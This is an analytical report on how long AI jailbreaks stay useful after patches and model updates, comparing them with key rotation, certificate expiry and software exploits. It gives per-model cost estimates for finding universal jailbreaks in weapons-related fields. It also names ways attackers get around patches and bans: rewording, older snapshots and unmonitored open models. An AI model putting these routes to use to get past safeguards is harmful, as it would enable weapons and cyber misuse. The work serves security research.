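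The jailbreaks that last longest on open models are often worth the least, because anyone with the weights can alter the model to remove its tendency to refuse and then no longer needs a jailbreak. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the New York Times that this had been very complicated a year earlier but that people could now do it from a phone, The Spokesman-Review reports. Once the refusals are removed, what an attacker gets from an open model depends on the model's ability.

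Open models also limit what a patch to a closed model can achieve. Kimi K2.7, an open model, found the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic's new classifier blocked one route to those findings, but the free route through Kimi remains. Techzine expects models as capable as Mythos to become openly available within a few years. If that happens, jailbreaks for today's best-guarded models will lose most of their value, even if no one patches them.

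### Old versions, and products that use them

AIM, the 2023 prompt, still worked more than seventeen months later on an old GPT-4 snapshot that the provider had kept in service. A provider can also keep two versions in service under one name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT on 6 August 2026 but left the July version in ChatGPT Work and its coding tool, Codex. A jailbreak that had stopped working on GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT that month might still have worked in Codex.

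A patch might reach one product or both, depending on where OpenAI made it. The August models run with the safeguards OpenAI had developed for the earlier ones, so a change to a shared classifier could protect both versions. A change in the August model's training would protect only ChatGPT. In OpenAI's own jailbreak test, which uses multi-turn attacks without the production safeguards, the new models performed about as well as their recent predecessors, so there is no sign that the update closed many jailbreaks in the model itself.

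The August models also replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, but attackers may still be able to use a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 Instant if the model remains available to developers through the API. OpenAI's announcement concerns ChatGPT, and the company notifies developers separately when it removes a model from the API. Only checking the API's model list on the day of the test can confirm whether the old version is still running.

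Products built by other companies add another delay. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it was available that day on Anthropic's own services, but customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait for those platforms to restore access. During the suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether a vendor could keep routing requests to a suspended model by default. The firm's concern was export law, but companies that buy AI through a vendor face the same uncertainty about patches. They may not know which version handles their requests, or whether the vendor has pinned the product to an older snapshot.

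### Other developers' models

A patch protects the services of the company that makes it. Researchers in Italy used poetry to get past the safeguards of 31 AI systems, The Spokesman-Review reports, so stopping that technique everywhere would take a separate fix for each one. One obstacle is that companies can learn of a jailbreak at different times. In 2025, CERT/CC notified X about "Inception" a month after it notified OpenAI.

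Publication also doesn't guarantee that every developer will act. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the public techniques that Timm and colleagues combined produced 448 distinct universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All four developers had access to the same public knowledge. FAR.AI has since published a minimum standard listing attacks that an advanced model should withstand, and describes them as public techniques that other leading developers already defend against.

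## What does it cost to repair or replace an expired jailbreak?

A patch wastes an attacker's earlier work on a jailbreak only if the jailbreak takes a lot of work to repair. Suppose someone needs seven hours to find a jailbreak and ten minutes to get around each patch. After five patches, they have spent just under eight hours. If every patch had forced them to find a new jailbreak, they would have spent 42 hours.

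In 2023, Shen and colleagues found that small rewordings, usually after fewer than ten tries, restored much of the success that community prompts had lost on GPT-3.5. Repair is probably harder now on services that retrain a classifier on many variants of each jailbreak, a method that blocked most altered attacks in Peng's tests. Most recent figures measure the cost of finding a new jailbreak, not of repairing an expired one. They still give a rough upper limit on the cost of repair, because an attacker has no reason to spend more on a repair than on a new jailbreak.

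### Searching through public techniques

Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques against each model, plus the 500 that their experienced tester had chosen. Each combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a field of harm, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Those that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests in that field and counted as universal if they succeeded on about 54 or more. The jailbreaks from the random search tended to work in only one field.

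On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations were universal, or about one in 16. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 were, or about one in 56. Far more of the tester's choices were universal, 385 of 500 on Grok and 231 of 500 on Gemini. The tester chose from the same building blocks but left out the ones that rarely help. Both approaches succeeded most in the same fields, so the tester seems to have used experience to exploit known weaknesses better, without exposing new ones.

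The group's headline costs, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are averages. They divide the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which puts the whole search at roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of those found were close relatives. The group therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tests combinations one at a time and stops at the first reliable one:

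cost ≈ price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried before one works.

The last term includes a correction for near-copies. Ten variations on one idea count as little more than one discovery, because an attacker who doesn't find the idea won't find any of the variations.

Much of the cost comes from checking whether a combination works reliably. The group's model assumes each check takes 103 requests, but an attacker can try each combination on eight requests first and drop the obvious failures. If one in ten passes, the average falls to about 18 requests per combination. The table gives estimates for an attacker who screens combinations this way.

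| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

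An attacker who skipped the first check would pay $719 to $954 on Grok in the four fields where the search succeeded. Changing the group's other assumptions also shifted the dollar figures considerably but kept the models in the same order.

The choice between the two cost measures matters more when comparing fields. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak on Grok at $24, which makes cyber the cheapest field, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four fields where Grok failed. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same few ideas.

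Near-copies are also less useful to an attacker who expects patches, because if the provider trains its classifier to recognise one idea, every jailbreak built on it may fail at once. An attacker with 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok therefore has far fewer than 385 independent backups.

All these figures cover providers' charges for using the models, but not the wages of the people who built FAR.AI's toolkit. They are therefore a reasonable guide to what a well-equipped group would pay to replace a jailbreak that has just stopped working, but a poor guide to a newcomer's costs.

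### What the $14,200 figure means

The group had no average to report for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used a statistical rule. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work. An attacker drawing combinations at random should expect to try more than 330 before finding one that works. The group applied the same reasoning to its own search and estimated that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200.

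The true cost could be much higher, and this kind of search might never succeed. The floor also depends on how much the group tested. If it had tried half as many combinations and all had failed, the floor would have been about half as high, even though the models would have been just as secure. Grok and Gemini have the same $14,200 floor for biological weapons because the search failed there too, so the figure can't show whether Claude is harder to jailbreak than Grok in that field.

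The $14,200 floor applies only to fixed combinations of these techniques. Timm and colleagues say the automated search methods they left out can be especially effective against the best-defended models. An attacker who uses one of those methods, or has a new idea, might pay less.

### What it costs in expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares the expert time needed to jailbreak two leading models released six months apart. On the first, an expert used an attack that was already public and got answers to requests about biological misuse in ten minutes. On the second, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well.

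The ten minutes cover finding and applying a published jailbreak, but not the time its discoverer spent. Part of the fortyfold difference therefore comes from having a published attack that still works. The rest probably reflects stronger safeguards on the second model, which would make any new attack harder to find, but two tests aren't enough to separate these effects.

The time needed also depends on the request and the provider. In his 2025 talk, Davies said his AISI team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Replacing a patched biological jailbreak could therefore take an attacker most of a working day, while replacing another kind on the same model might take only a few minutes.

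AISI's more recent published times are for cybersecurity. They were six hours for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and in some cases only hours for GPT-5.6. Penligent reports that AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find methods similar to the ones OpenAI had just fixed.

| Model | Kind of request | Expert time | Attack used | Source |
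|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes | Already public | UK AI Security Institute |
| Later of the two models | Biological | Over 7 hours | New | UK AI Security Institute |
| One model, 2025 | Biological | About 5 hours | Not given | Davies |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes | Not given | Davies |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours | New | The Decoder |
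| GPT-5.6, before release, 2026 | Cyber | Some within hours | New | Penligent |

These times don't form a trend, because the later tests cover a different subject. The six hours on GPT-5.5 may mean that cyber safeguards have reached about the level of the best biological ones in 2025. The newest models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. When AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, the scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the improvements mainly to developers' work on their defences.

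The cost of finding a jailbreak depends heavily on the method. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, while FAR.AI's random search and its expert both failed to find one. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, AISI's work would cost $1,200, far below FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests of GPT-5.5 may not have faced the same safeguards, since OpenAI updated them after AISI's report. Even so, a skilled person can succeed with a new attack on a model that resists combinations of old ones.

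Davies calls time a rough measure. His testers had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading developers, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The cost also varies with what counts as success. At $200 an hour, the 100-hour attack that got answers to all eight questions in Anthropic's trials would cost $20,000.

A new jailbreak doesn't necessarily give worse answers than the one it replaces. The UK AI Security Institute says that its universal jailbreaks produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Timm and colleagues didn't check the accuracy of their answers, but they cite recent work suggesting that the loss of quality from jailbreaking disappears as models become more capable. Anthropic, however, found that two attacks that evaded its first classifier design sharply lowered the model's science scores. An attacker whose best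 jailbreak has expired may therefore have to test the quality of a new one's answers as well as its success rate, which adds to the cost.

### Bans and limits on access

Neither FAR.AI's costs nor AISI's times include the cost of losing accounts. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* lists the model's safeguards, which include account-level signals and enforcement and different levels of access for different users. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it wants to make prohibited hacking more difficult, uncertain and detectable. A provider that detects an attack can act against the account behind it as well as refuse the request.

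Bans should add most to the cost of a long search. At FAR.AI's success rate on Gemini, an attacker would try about 56 combinations before finding a universal jailbreak. Testing each one on eight harmful requests would take about 450 requests, most of which would fail. As an invented example, suppose a moderately strict provider closed an account after 20 suspicious requests and a replacement cost $20. The search would use up about 22 accounts, adding about $450 to the $278 that FAR.AI estimates for the search itself and more than doubling the total cost.

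The same policy would hardly affect an attacker who needed fewer than ten tries to repair an old prompt, so a ban works best when patches also block simple rewordings. Attackers may also avoid some bans by developing a jailbreak on an unmonitored open model before trying it on the commercial one. Chu's group found that this works well for some methods and badly for bare suffixes.

Restricting access also makes an expired jailbreak harder to replace. If a provider offers its strongest model only to approved customers, an attacker has to gain approval or take over an approved account before searching for a new one. More permissive access can make the search easier. The UK AI Security Institute warns that services that let customers fine-tune a model or that leave out some of the usual safeguards may open new weaknesses that are hard to fix. An attacker shut out of one interface may find an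 easier way in through another.

### What published techniques still save an attacker

FAR.AI's results are the best available evidence on how useful a published technique remains after the original prompt stops working, although the group didn't test the original prompts. FAR.AI estimates in its announcement that a person could find the material for some of the successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of searching online. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, an attacker with the right software could turn this material into a working jailbreak for under $600 in cyber and for a few hundred dollars at most in every other field except biological weapons.

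The same techniques failed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, including the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic began deploying in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. On these models, a publicly known prompt technique seems to save an attacker little, at least when combined with other known techniques in the ways FAR.AI tried. It may still help an expert who can add something new, but the published tests don't measure how much.

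Published search methods may keep more of their value, as Takemoto's did on GPT-3.5. Some newer ones can adapt to a commercial service using only its responses. Timm and colleagues left measuring the cost of these methods to a later version of the test.

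## Does updating a model work like changing a key?

People who run encrypted systems change their keys regularly so that stolen keys stop being useful. AI providers replace their models every few months, and old jailbreaks often stop working when they do. But unlike a new key, which is unrelated to the old one, a new model usually has a lot in common with its predecessor.

### What changing a key achieves

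A cryptographic key is a secret, usually random, number that a computer uses to encrypt or sign data. The standard guidance on managing keys, *Recommendation for Key Management* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the time during which people may use a particular key its cryptoperiod. It suggests one to three years for a private key that signs documents, under two years for a key that encrypts data, and a single transaction for some keys that set up a connection. The current edition dates from 2020. Barker and Barker (2025) drafted a replacement, which was not yet final when *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?*, from the security firm Encryption Consulting, described its status.

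Key rotation means replacing a key at the end of its cryptoperiod. In the form NIST calls re-keying, the owner generates the new key without using the old one. Suppose all keys are equally likely and an attacker has ruled out half of them by trial, doubling the chance that the next guess is right. If the owner now draws a new key at random, it is as likely to be in the half the attacker ruled out as in the other half, so the earlier guesses don't help the attacker find it.

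Rotation does little against guessing, though. If a key has N possible values, an attacker needs about N/2 guesses on average when the key never changes and N when it changes after every guess, so rotation can at most double the work. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is far too many to guess with or without rotation.

The larger benefit of changing a key is that it limits the damage from theft. NIST notes that breaking into the system that holds a key may take an attacker fewer resources than a cryptographic attack. A stolen key, like a jailbreak, takes almost no effort to reuse, but changing the key stops the thief from using it on new data, even if the owner never learns of the theft. The thief can still read any old data they copied, just as someone with a jailbreak keeps the answers they already have.

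NIST says an owner who learns that a key has been stolen must stop protecting new data with it and revoke it, which means withdrawing it before its cryptoperiod ends and notifying everyone who relies on it.

Changing keys more often isn't always safer. NIST warns that where people distribute keys by hand, frequent changes create more chances for mistakes and might increase the risk of exposure. Frequent changes can also backfire where keeping a service running matters most and the process for changing keys is error-prone. Frequent model updates carry a similar risk, because a provider that replaces a model without resetting the classifier around it may start blocking many harmless requests.

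### Why a new model isn't an independent draw

NIST distinguishes re-keying from key update, in which the owner computes the new key from the old one. Anyone who obtains one key and knows the procedure can work out all the later ones, so NIST forbids key update in federal applications. A model update is closer to key update than to re-keying. Developers often build a new version on the same pretrained weights as the last one, and even a model trained from scratch may share much of its predecessor's data and training methods. An attacker can't compute the next model's weaknesses from the last one's, but knowing the old ones should help find the new ones.

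In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much jailbreaks depend on shared weights. They fine-tuned each of eight open models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on five ordinary tasks, such as arithmetic or programming. GCG suffixes developed on a model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than on those of unrelated models. They succeeded 32% to 56% as often as suffixes developed directly on the descendant, depending on the model.

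An attack the group designed to carry over succeeded much more often, on 63% to 89% of requests on average. Adding reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered its success rate by only 5 to 13 percentage points.

These experiments probably overstate how well attacks would carry over from one commercial version to the next. The models are small, and the fine-tuning wasn't meant to stop jailbreaks. A vendor that retrains against known attacks and adds new classifiers changes its system much more.

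Models with different weights can have the same weaknesses. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 33 kinds of jailbreak, each with 313 harmful requests, on 20 open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, including several successive releases. They also measured how similar the models were internally by checking whether two models treated the same harmless prompts as close in meaning. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Every highly similar pair shared jailbreaks, as did some dissimilar pairs.

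The group then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The two models became more alike and jailbreaks carried over better, which suggests that similarity is a cause of the transfer. This could matter for successive versions if a developer trains a new model partly on its predecessor's answers. But the main measure is how well one can predict which jailbreaks will carry over, not the share that will.

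A simple test of the key analogy would compare the chance that an old jailbreak works on the new version with the chance that a new, untested prompt of the same kind does. If updating a model were like changing a key, the two chances would be equal, because the old key is no more or less likely to work than any other untested key. But the old jailbreak does better than the new prompt when the versions share the weakness it exploits, as in Tan's experiments. It can do worse when the new version detects its wording, as GPT-3.5's November 2023 snapshot seemed to.

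Retraining has a random element, since even models trained the same way can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. A jailbreak that depends on these random differences may stop working after the next training run, much as an old key stops working after a key change.

A provider wouldn't want fully independent updates anyway, because it would lose its earlier fixes. Sangfor retrains its classifier on the data from every previous round for this reason. A new key doesn't have to build on the old one, because nothing an attacker learned about the old key helps against the new one.

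### Work that survives a change of key

Some attacks on encryption also keep working after a change of key. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two computers agree on a secret key for a connection by combining private random numbers with a large prime number that everyone may know. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) showed that most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime, which many servers shared. Its attack, Logjam, targeted 512-bit primes, a weak size left over from US export rules of the 1990s. After a week of preparation for each prime, breaking a connection took about 70 seconds. In early 2015, two primes accounted for 92% of the popular websites that still accepted the weak size. Spread over 10,000 connections, the week of preparation adds about a minute to each, just as the effort of finding a universal jailbreak is spread over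 every use of it. Using a new key for every connection didn't help, because the prime stayed the same. The main browsers responded by rejecting short primes.

In language models, the closest thing to the shared prime is probably the pretrained model that a series of versions is built on. An attacker can work on it once and use the results against everything built from it, including versions that don't exist yet. Tan's experiments support this, but jailbreaks from their strongest method also often worked on descendants of unrelated models, with many success rates above 60%. Other shared features must therefore matter too, possibly similar training data or the conflict between following instructions and refusing some of them, which every chat model has to some degree.

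A shared ancestor helps an attacker less than a shared prime does. Once Adrian and colleagues had done the preparation for a prime, they could break essentially any exchange that used it, while a jailbreak developed on an ancestor only has a better chance of working on models descended from it. But a shared ancestor is harder to replace. A server's operator can switch to a longer prime or a different kind of key exchange, while a developer has to train another model. Angell's results suggest that even a new model might share many of the old weaknesses.

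### Cost, responsibility and knowledge

The table compares the two kinds of change.

| | Changing a key | Updating a model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new one independent of the old? | Yes, if the owner generates it afresh | Partly, because versions share data, methods and often weights |
| What does a change cost? | Little to generate a key, sometimes a lot to distribute it | About a day for a classifier, weeks to months for a model, plus any wrong refusals |
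| Who must act? | The owner and everyone who shares or relies on the key | The provider for a hosted model, every user for an open-weight one |
| Does the defender know what the attacker has? | Not always, but the owner knows which key to replace | Often not, and there may be no single thing to replace |

Generating a key takes a fraction of a second, but NIST says the costs of changing one can be "painfully high". An organisation may have to decrypt and re-encrypt a very large database, or reach a great many people who hold copies of the key. If attackers steal a certificate authority's master signing key, everyone who trusts the authority has to install a replacement, often by an expensive physical procedure. Updating a hosted model is easier in this respect, because one change on the provider's servers reaches all users except those on older snapshots.

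Keys have the advantage in the last row. NIST calls a theft that nobody detects the worst kind of key compromise, but even then the owner can list every key in use and replace them all. A model provider can't list every jailbreak that works on its model, and can only test the ones it knows or can think of.

### Why web certificates now expire sooner

Web certificates show what happens when a defence depends on somebody noticing a problem and everyone else hearing about it. A certificate is a file in which a certificate authority, usually a company, vouches that a public key belongs to a website. The site's owner keeps the matching private key secret. An attacker who steals the private key and can intercept the site's traffic can impersonate the site until the certificate stops being valid.

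Under industry rules, authorities must revoke some certificates within 24 hours. Browsers can find out by checking published lists or an online service. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a rule change by the industry body for certificate authorities and browser makers, explains why relying on revocation alone doesn't work. Authorities don't always revoke bad certificates on time, even when they know exactly which ones to revoke. Loading one web page can require dozens of checks with outside services, and browsers may give up if the answers are slow. Expiry dates are far more reliable because the browser only has to compare the date in the certificate with the clock.

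The ballot cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 in stages. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the schedule:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

According to Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates* (updated November 2026), the 200-day limit is now in force and the later dates still stand. Some organisations face tighter limits sooner. UW–Madison's *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025) tells staff to expect a 90-day limit from 31 December 2026 because of a policy at the university's supplier.

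If a thief steals a private key at a random point in a certificate's life and nobody revokes the certificate, it stays valid for another 199 days on average under the old limit and about 24 days under the new one. When the certificate expires, the thief loses access only if the owner also changes the key, since NIST allows owners to renew a certificate with the same key until the key's cryptoperiod ends.

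All four browser makers and 25 certificate authorities voted for the ballot, five authorities abstained, and nobody voted against it. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes one of the abstainers, the Taiwanese authority TWCA, which thought the step from 100 days to 47 was too drastic. It feared that sites unable to automate their renewals might abandon encryption.

### Blocking a jailbreak or letting it expire

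Blocking a known jailbreak is like revoking a certificate, and replacing the model or its classifier on a schedule is like letting certificates expire. A provider has one advantage over a certificate authority, which is that every request to a hosted model passes through its servers, so it doesn't have to rely on millions of browsers to check a list. But it has more trouble identifying what to block, because an attacker can reword a jailbreak, while a thief can't alter a certificate or its serial number without invalidating the signature.

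Updating a model on a schedule is most useful against jailbreaks the provider hasn't heard of, such as the privately shared "Anarchy" prompts. The key analogy fits here, because regular changes limit how long a secret is useful even if the provider never discovers it.

However, a browser that enforces expiry dates rejects an expired certificate every time, whereas an update only gives a jailbreak some chance of failing. If private jailbreaks had a 50% chance of surviving each scheduled update, independent of earlier updates, about one in eight would survive three updates. The real share would probably be higher, because a jailbreak that survives one update may well depend on something the versions share. The provider also has to withdraw the old version, or attackers can keep using the jailbreak on it.

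The analogy is most misleading about how often to update. Changing keys twice as often roughly halves the time a stolen key stays useful. A provider that releases new versions twice as often from the same pretrained model might change very little that an attacker depends on, like a site owner who renews a certificate without replacing the stolen key. A deeper change, such as adding layered defences, could do more.

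## Do jailbreaks lose value as disclosed software exploits do?

Jailbreaks and disclosed software exploits lose value in only partly similar ways. After someone discloses a flaw in ordinary software, attacks that use it can multiply before they decline, because each computer stays exposed until its owner installs the fix. A provider that hosts its own model can stop a jailbreak for all its users on the same day.

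In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw that attackers could misuse, and an exploit is the code or method that misuses it. Disclosure means making the flaw public. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers haven't fixed or don't know about.

### How long undisclosed flaws last

Attacks on undisclosed flaws are hard to count because they usually come to light only afterwards. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras used data from customers of Symantec, the antivirus company where they worked, to identify 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously detected 11 of these attacks, according to The Register (2012). *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports that the attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months and averaged 312 days. The sample is small and could not include flaws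 that never became public.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-days and the exploits built for them. These had a life expectancy of 6.9 years (The Intercept, 2017). A quarter didn't survive 18 months and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years, according to the news release *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017). Almost 40% were still unknown to the public. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted a long or short life, and severe flaws were no more likely to be fixed quickly than minor ones.

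The two averages differ so much because Bilge and Dumitras measured how long attacks went on before disclosure, while Ablon and Bogart measured how long a flaw stayed unknown to the public. In a talk also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon warned that the results apply only to similar datasets.

RAND's figures fit a constant risk of exposure fairly well. If every flaw had a 13.5% chance of becoming public each year, the average life would be 6.9 years, a quarter would be public within two years and a quarter would stay secret for more than 9.6. The community jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 instead worked for months and then failed together when OpenAI changed the model. Some of RAND's exploits also stopped working by accident, when an upgrade changed the software they relied on, but each upgrade affected only one program.

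No ChatGPT jailbreak could have reached the average age RAND reported, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. A private jailbreak also depends on a model that the provider may replace within months, while the flaws RAND studied were often in code that stayed in use for years. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) found a median exploitable lifetime of 4.18 years for flaws in widely used encryption libraries. That lifetime runs from the release of the first flawed version to the release of the patch, so it includes time when nobody knew about the flaw.

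### From disclosure to attack

Both developers and attackers can learn from the disclosure of a software flaw. Bilge and Dumitras found that the volume of attacks on a flaw rose up to 100,000-fold after disclosure.

That figure is a maximum, and the study covered only flaws that attackers had already chosen to use. Other evidence is mixed. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites work by Mitra and Ransbotham as showing that even untimely disclosures don't seem to increase the volume of attacks, while *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites the same pair as finding that disclosure brings attacks forward. Both could be true if disclosure affects the timing of attacks more than their number.

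Attackers now seem to need much less time to exploit a disclosed flaw. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reproduces figures from the Zero Day Clock, a website that compares the date of each flaw's disclosure with the date of its first known exploit. The median gap fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to 68 days for 2021, 5.3 days for 2023 and zero for 2025. The share of flaws with an exploit on or before the day of disclosure rose from 19% to 54%.

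The Clock covers only flaws that somebody eventually exploited, which Mayoral-Vilches puts at under 1% of all recent disclosures. So a median of zero doesn't mean that attackers use the typical new flaw at once. The zero is also partly due to rounding, because a flaw disclosed in the morning and exploited that evening counts as zero days.

Recent years also look faster because the data end on 1 July 2026 and omit any flaw first exploited after that. A flaw disclosed in 2025 had at most 18 months to attract an exploit, so the median for that year could not have reached 771 days. The cutoff can't explain most of the fall, because flaws disclosed in 2023 had at least two and a half years and their median was still under a week.

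Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which sells an AI defence product that the paper promotes, but he doesn't attribute the trend to AI. Most of the fall came before AI agents could do this kind of work. He also checked the trend against the European Union's database of exploited flaws, where the median fell from 202 days for 2021 to five for 2023. But all but four of the database's 1,632 records also appear in the equivalent US catalogue, so the check mainly shows that the trend holds under a different dating method.

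Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, show how much the results depend on accurate dates. They collected public records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and traced every date to its source. In their first attempt, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. Correcting this error alone cut the number of flaws that appeared to have been exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

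After further corrections, the evidence of exploitation came a median of 298 days after disclosure for 2,389 flaws, and before disclosure for another 69. This median does not necessarily contradict the Clock's zero, because it pools flaws from many years and most of its dates record when a catalogue listed a flaw, which can be long after the first attack. The Clock uses the first public sign of an exploit, which may come before any attack.

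The records also lack patch dates for most flaws, with only 590 of the 3,758 having one. In 59 cases the patch came clearly after the evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days, but 50 of those intervals are counted from a catalogue listing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy conclude that such an interval is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true exposure. No record gave the date of the first report to the vendor, so response lag could not be calculated for any flaw. Public accounts of jailbreaks have the same gaps and cover far fewer cases.

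### Many more disclosures, about as many attacks

If every disclosure helped attackers equally, a surge in disclosures should bring a surge in attacks. Mosk tested this using Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. He compared 13 of these companies with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude, and with 26 other large firms that didn't yet have access.

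The Glasswing companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. Compared with the other large firms, public exploit code for their products kept pace with disclosures. But the number of flaws that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Before the launch, the 13 companies disclosed about 380 flaws a month, so 6.5 was 1.7% of the total. If disclosures rise by two thirds to about 630, 6.5 would be 1.0%.

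Mosk thinks the result fits attackers with limited capacity who pick only the most promising flaws. The counts are too small to prove that attacks stayed level. They rule out a doubling but not a moderate change in either direction. Attackers may also still use some of the flaws after three months.

An attacker with one good universal jailbreak has a similar reason to ignore others. Any one of the hundreds that FAR.AI found on Grok 4.5 might be enough until xAI blocked it. The number of published jailbreaks is therefore a poor guide to how much misuse to expect. Glasswing is a favourable case because the companies were searching for flaws in order to fix them, whereas people often post a jailbreak before the provider has heard of it.

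### Why attackers keep old exploits

Most attackers don't build a new exploit while the old one is still profitable. Allodi and colleagues attribute this to the fixed cost of writing a reliable exploit, which takes a lot of skilled work. Maintaining one costs almost nothing, so attackers do best to wait until the old exploit earns too little before replacing it.

In their model, an attacker targets N computers, and an exploit works on a share θ of them. Owners install patches at a rate λ, so the number still exposed after time t is

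Nθe^(−λt).

Research shows that it may take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. Suppose it takes exactly 180 days, 10,000 computers are exposed at the start, and a constant share of those still exposed is patched each day. Half are still exposed after about 54 days, 1,000 after six months and about 100 after a year. The exploit loses value steadily rather than failing on a single day.

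A second exploit, added at time T, brings in revenue only from computers that the first one couldn't reach. If the first works on a share θ₁ and the two together on a share θ₂, and each exposed computer is worth r, the attacker's revenue at a later time t is

rN[θ₁e^(−λt) + (θ₂ − θ₁)e^(−λ(t−T))].

Two flaws in the same version of a program expose the same computers, so θ₂ equals θ₁ and the second term disappears. The attacker would pay to develop the second exploit and gain nothing. The model therefore predicts that attackers will mainly use one exploit per software version and wait a long time before building another.

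The group tested these predictions on about two million attack records from Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. As predicted, repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common kind. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the study, found that an exploit lasted two years before attackers replaced it. The arrival of new exploits depended on how often the software changed, not on how long people had known about a flaw.

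One apparent exception to the model is useful for thinking about jailbreaks. Attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, though the model predicts they wouldn't bother. The second exploit was a rearranged copy of the first with different variable names, so it took almost no work to make.

Symantec recorded the attacks its software detected, whether or not the target was still vulnerable. At the patching speed in the example above, almost none of the 10,000 computers would still be vulnerable after 1,000 days. Either many owners patched far more slowly than that, or attackers kept sending exploits that mostly failed. Allodi and colleagues also accept that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce the same pattern even if attackers were not reluctant to work. Their data date from 2013 or earlier and cover mass attacks, not attacks on a few valuable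 targets.

The slow attackers in this study are consistent with the fast ones in the Zero Day Clock. The Clock records how soon the first exploit appears for the few flaws that attract one, and Allodi's group studied what attackers in general kept using. One skilled group can exploit a new flaw within hours while most attackers still use a tool from two years earlier.

Whether jailbreakers behave the same way depends mainly on how hard a jailbreak is to replace. In the model, as the cost of a new exploit approaches zero, the attacker has no reason to wait. Light rewording restored many of the 2023 community prompts in fewer than ten tries, which is closer to the Internet Explorer case than to writing a new exploit. On a language model where a new universal jailbreak takes an expert seven hours, attackers should hold on to a working one as long as they can.

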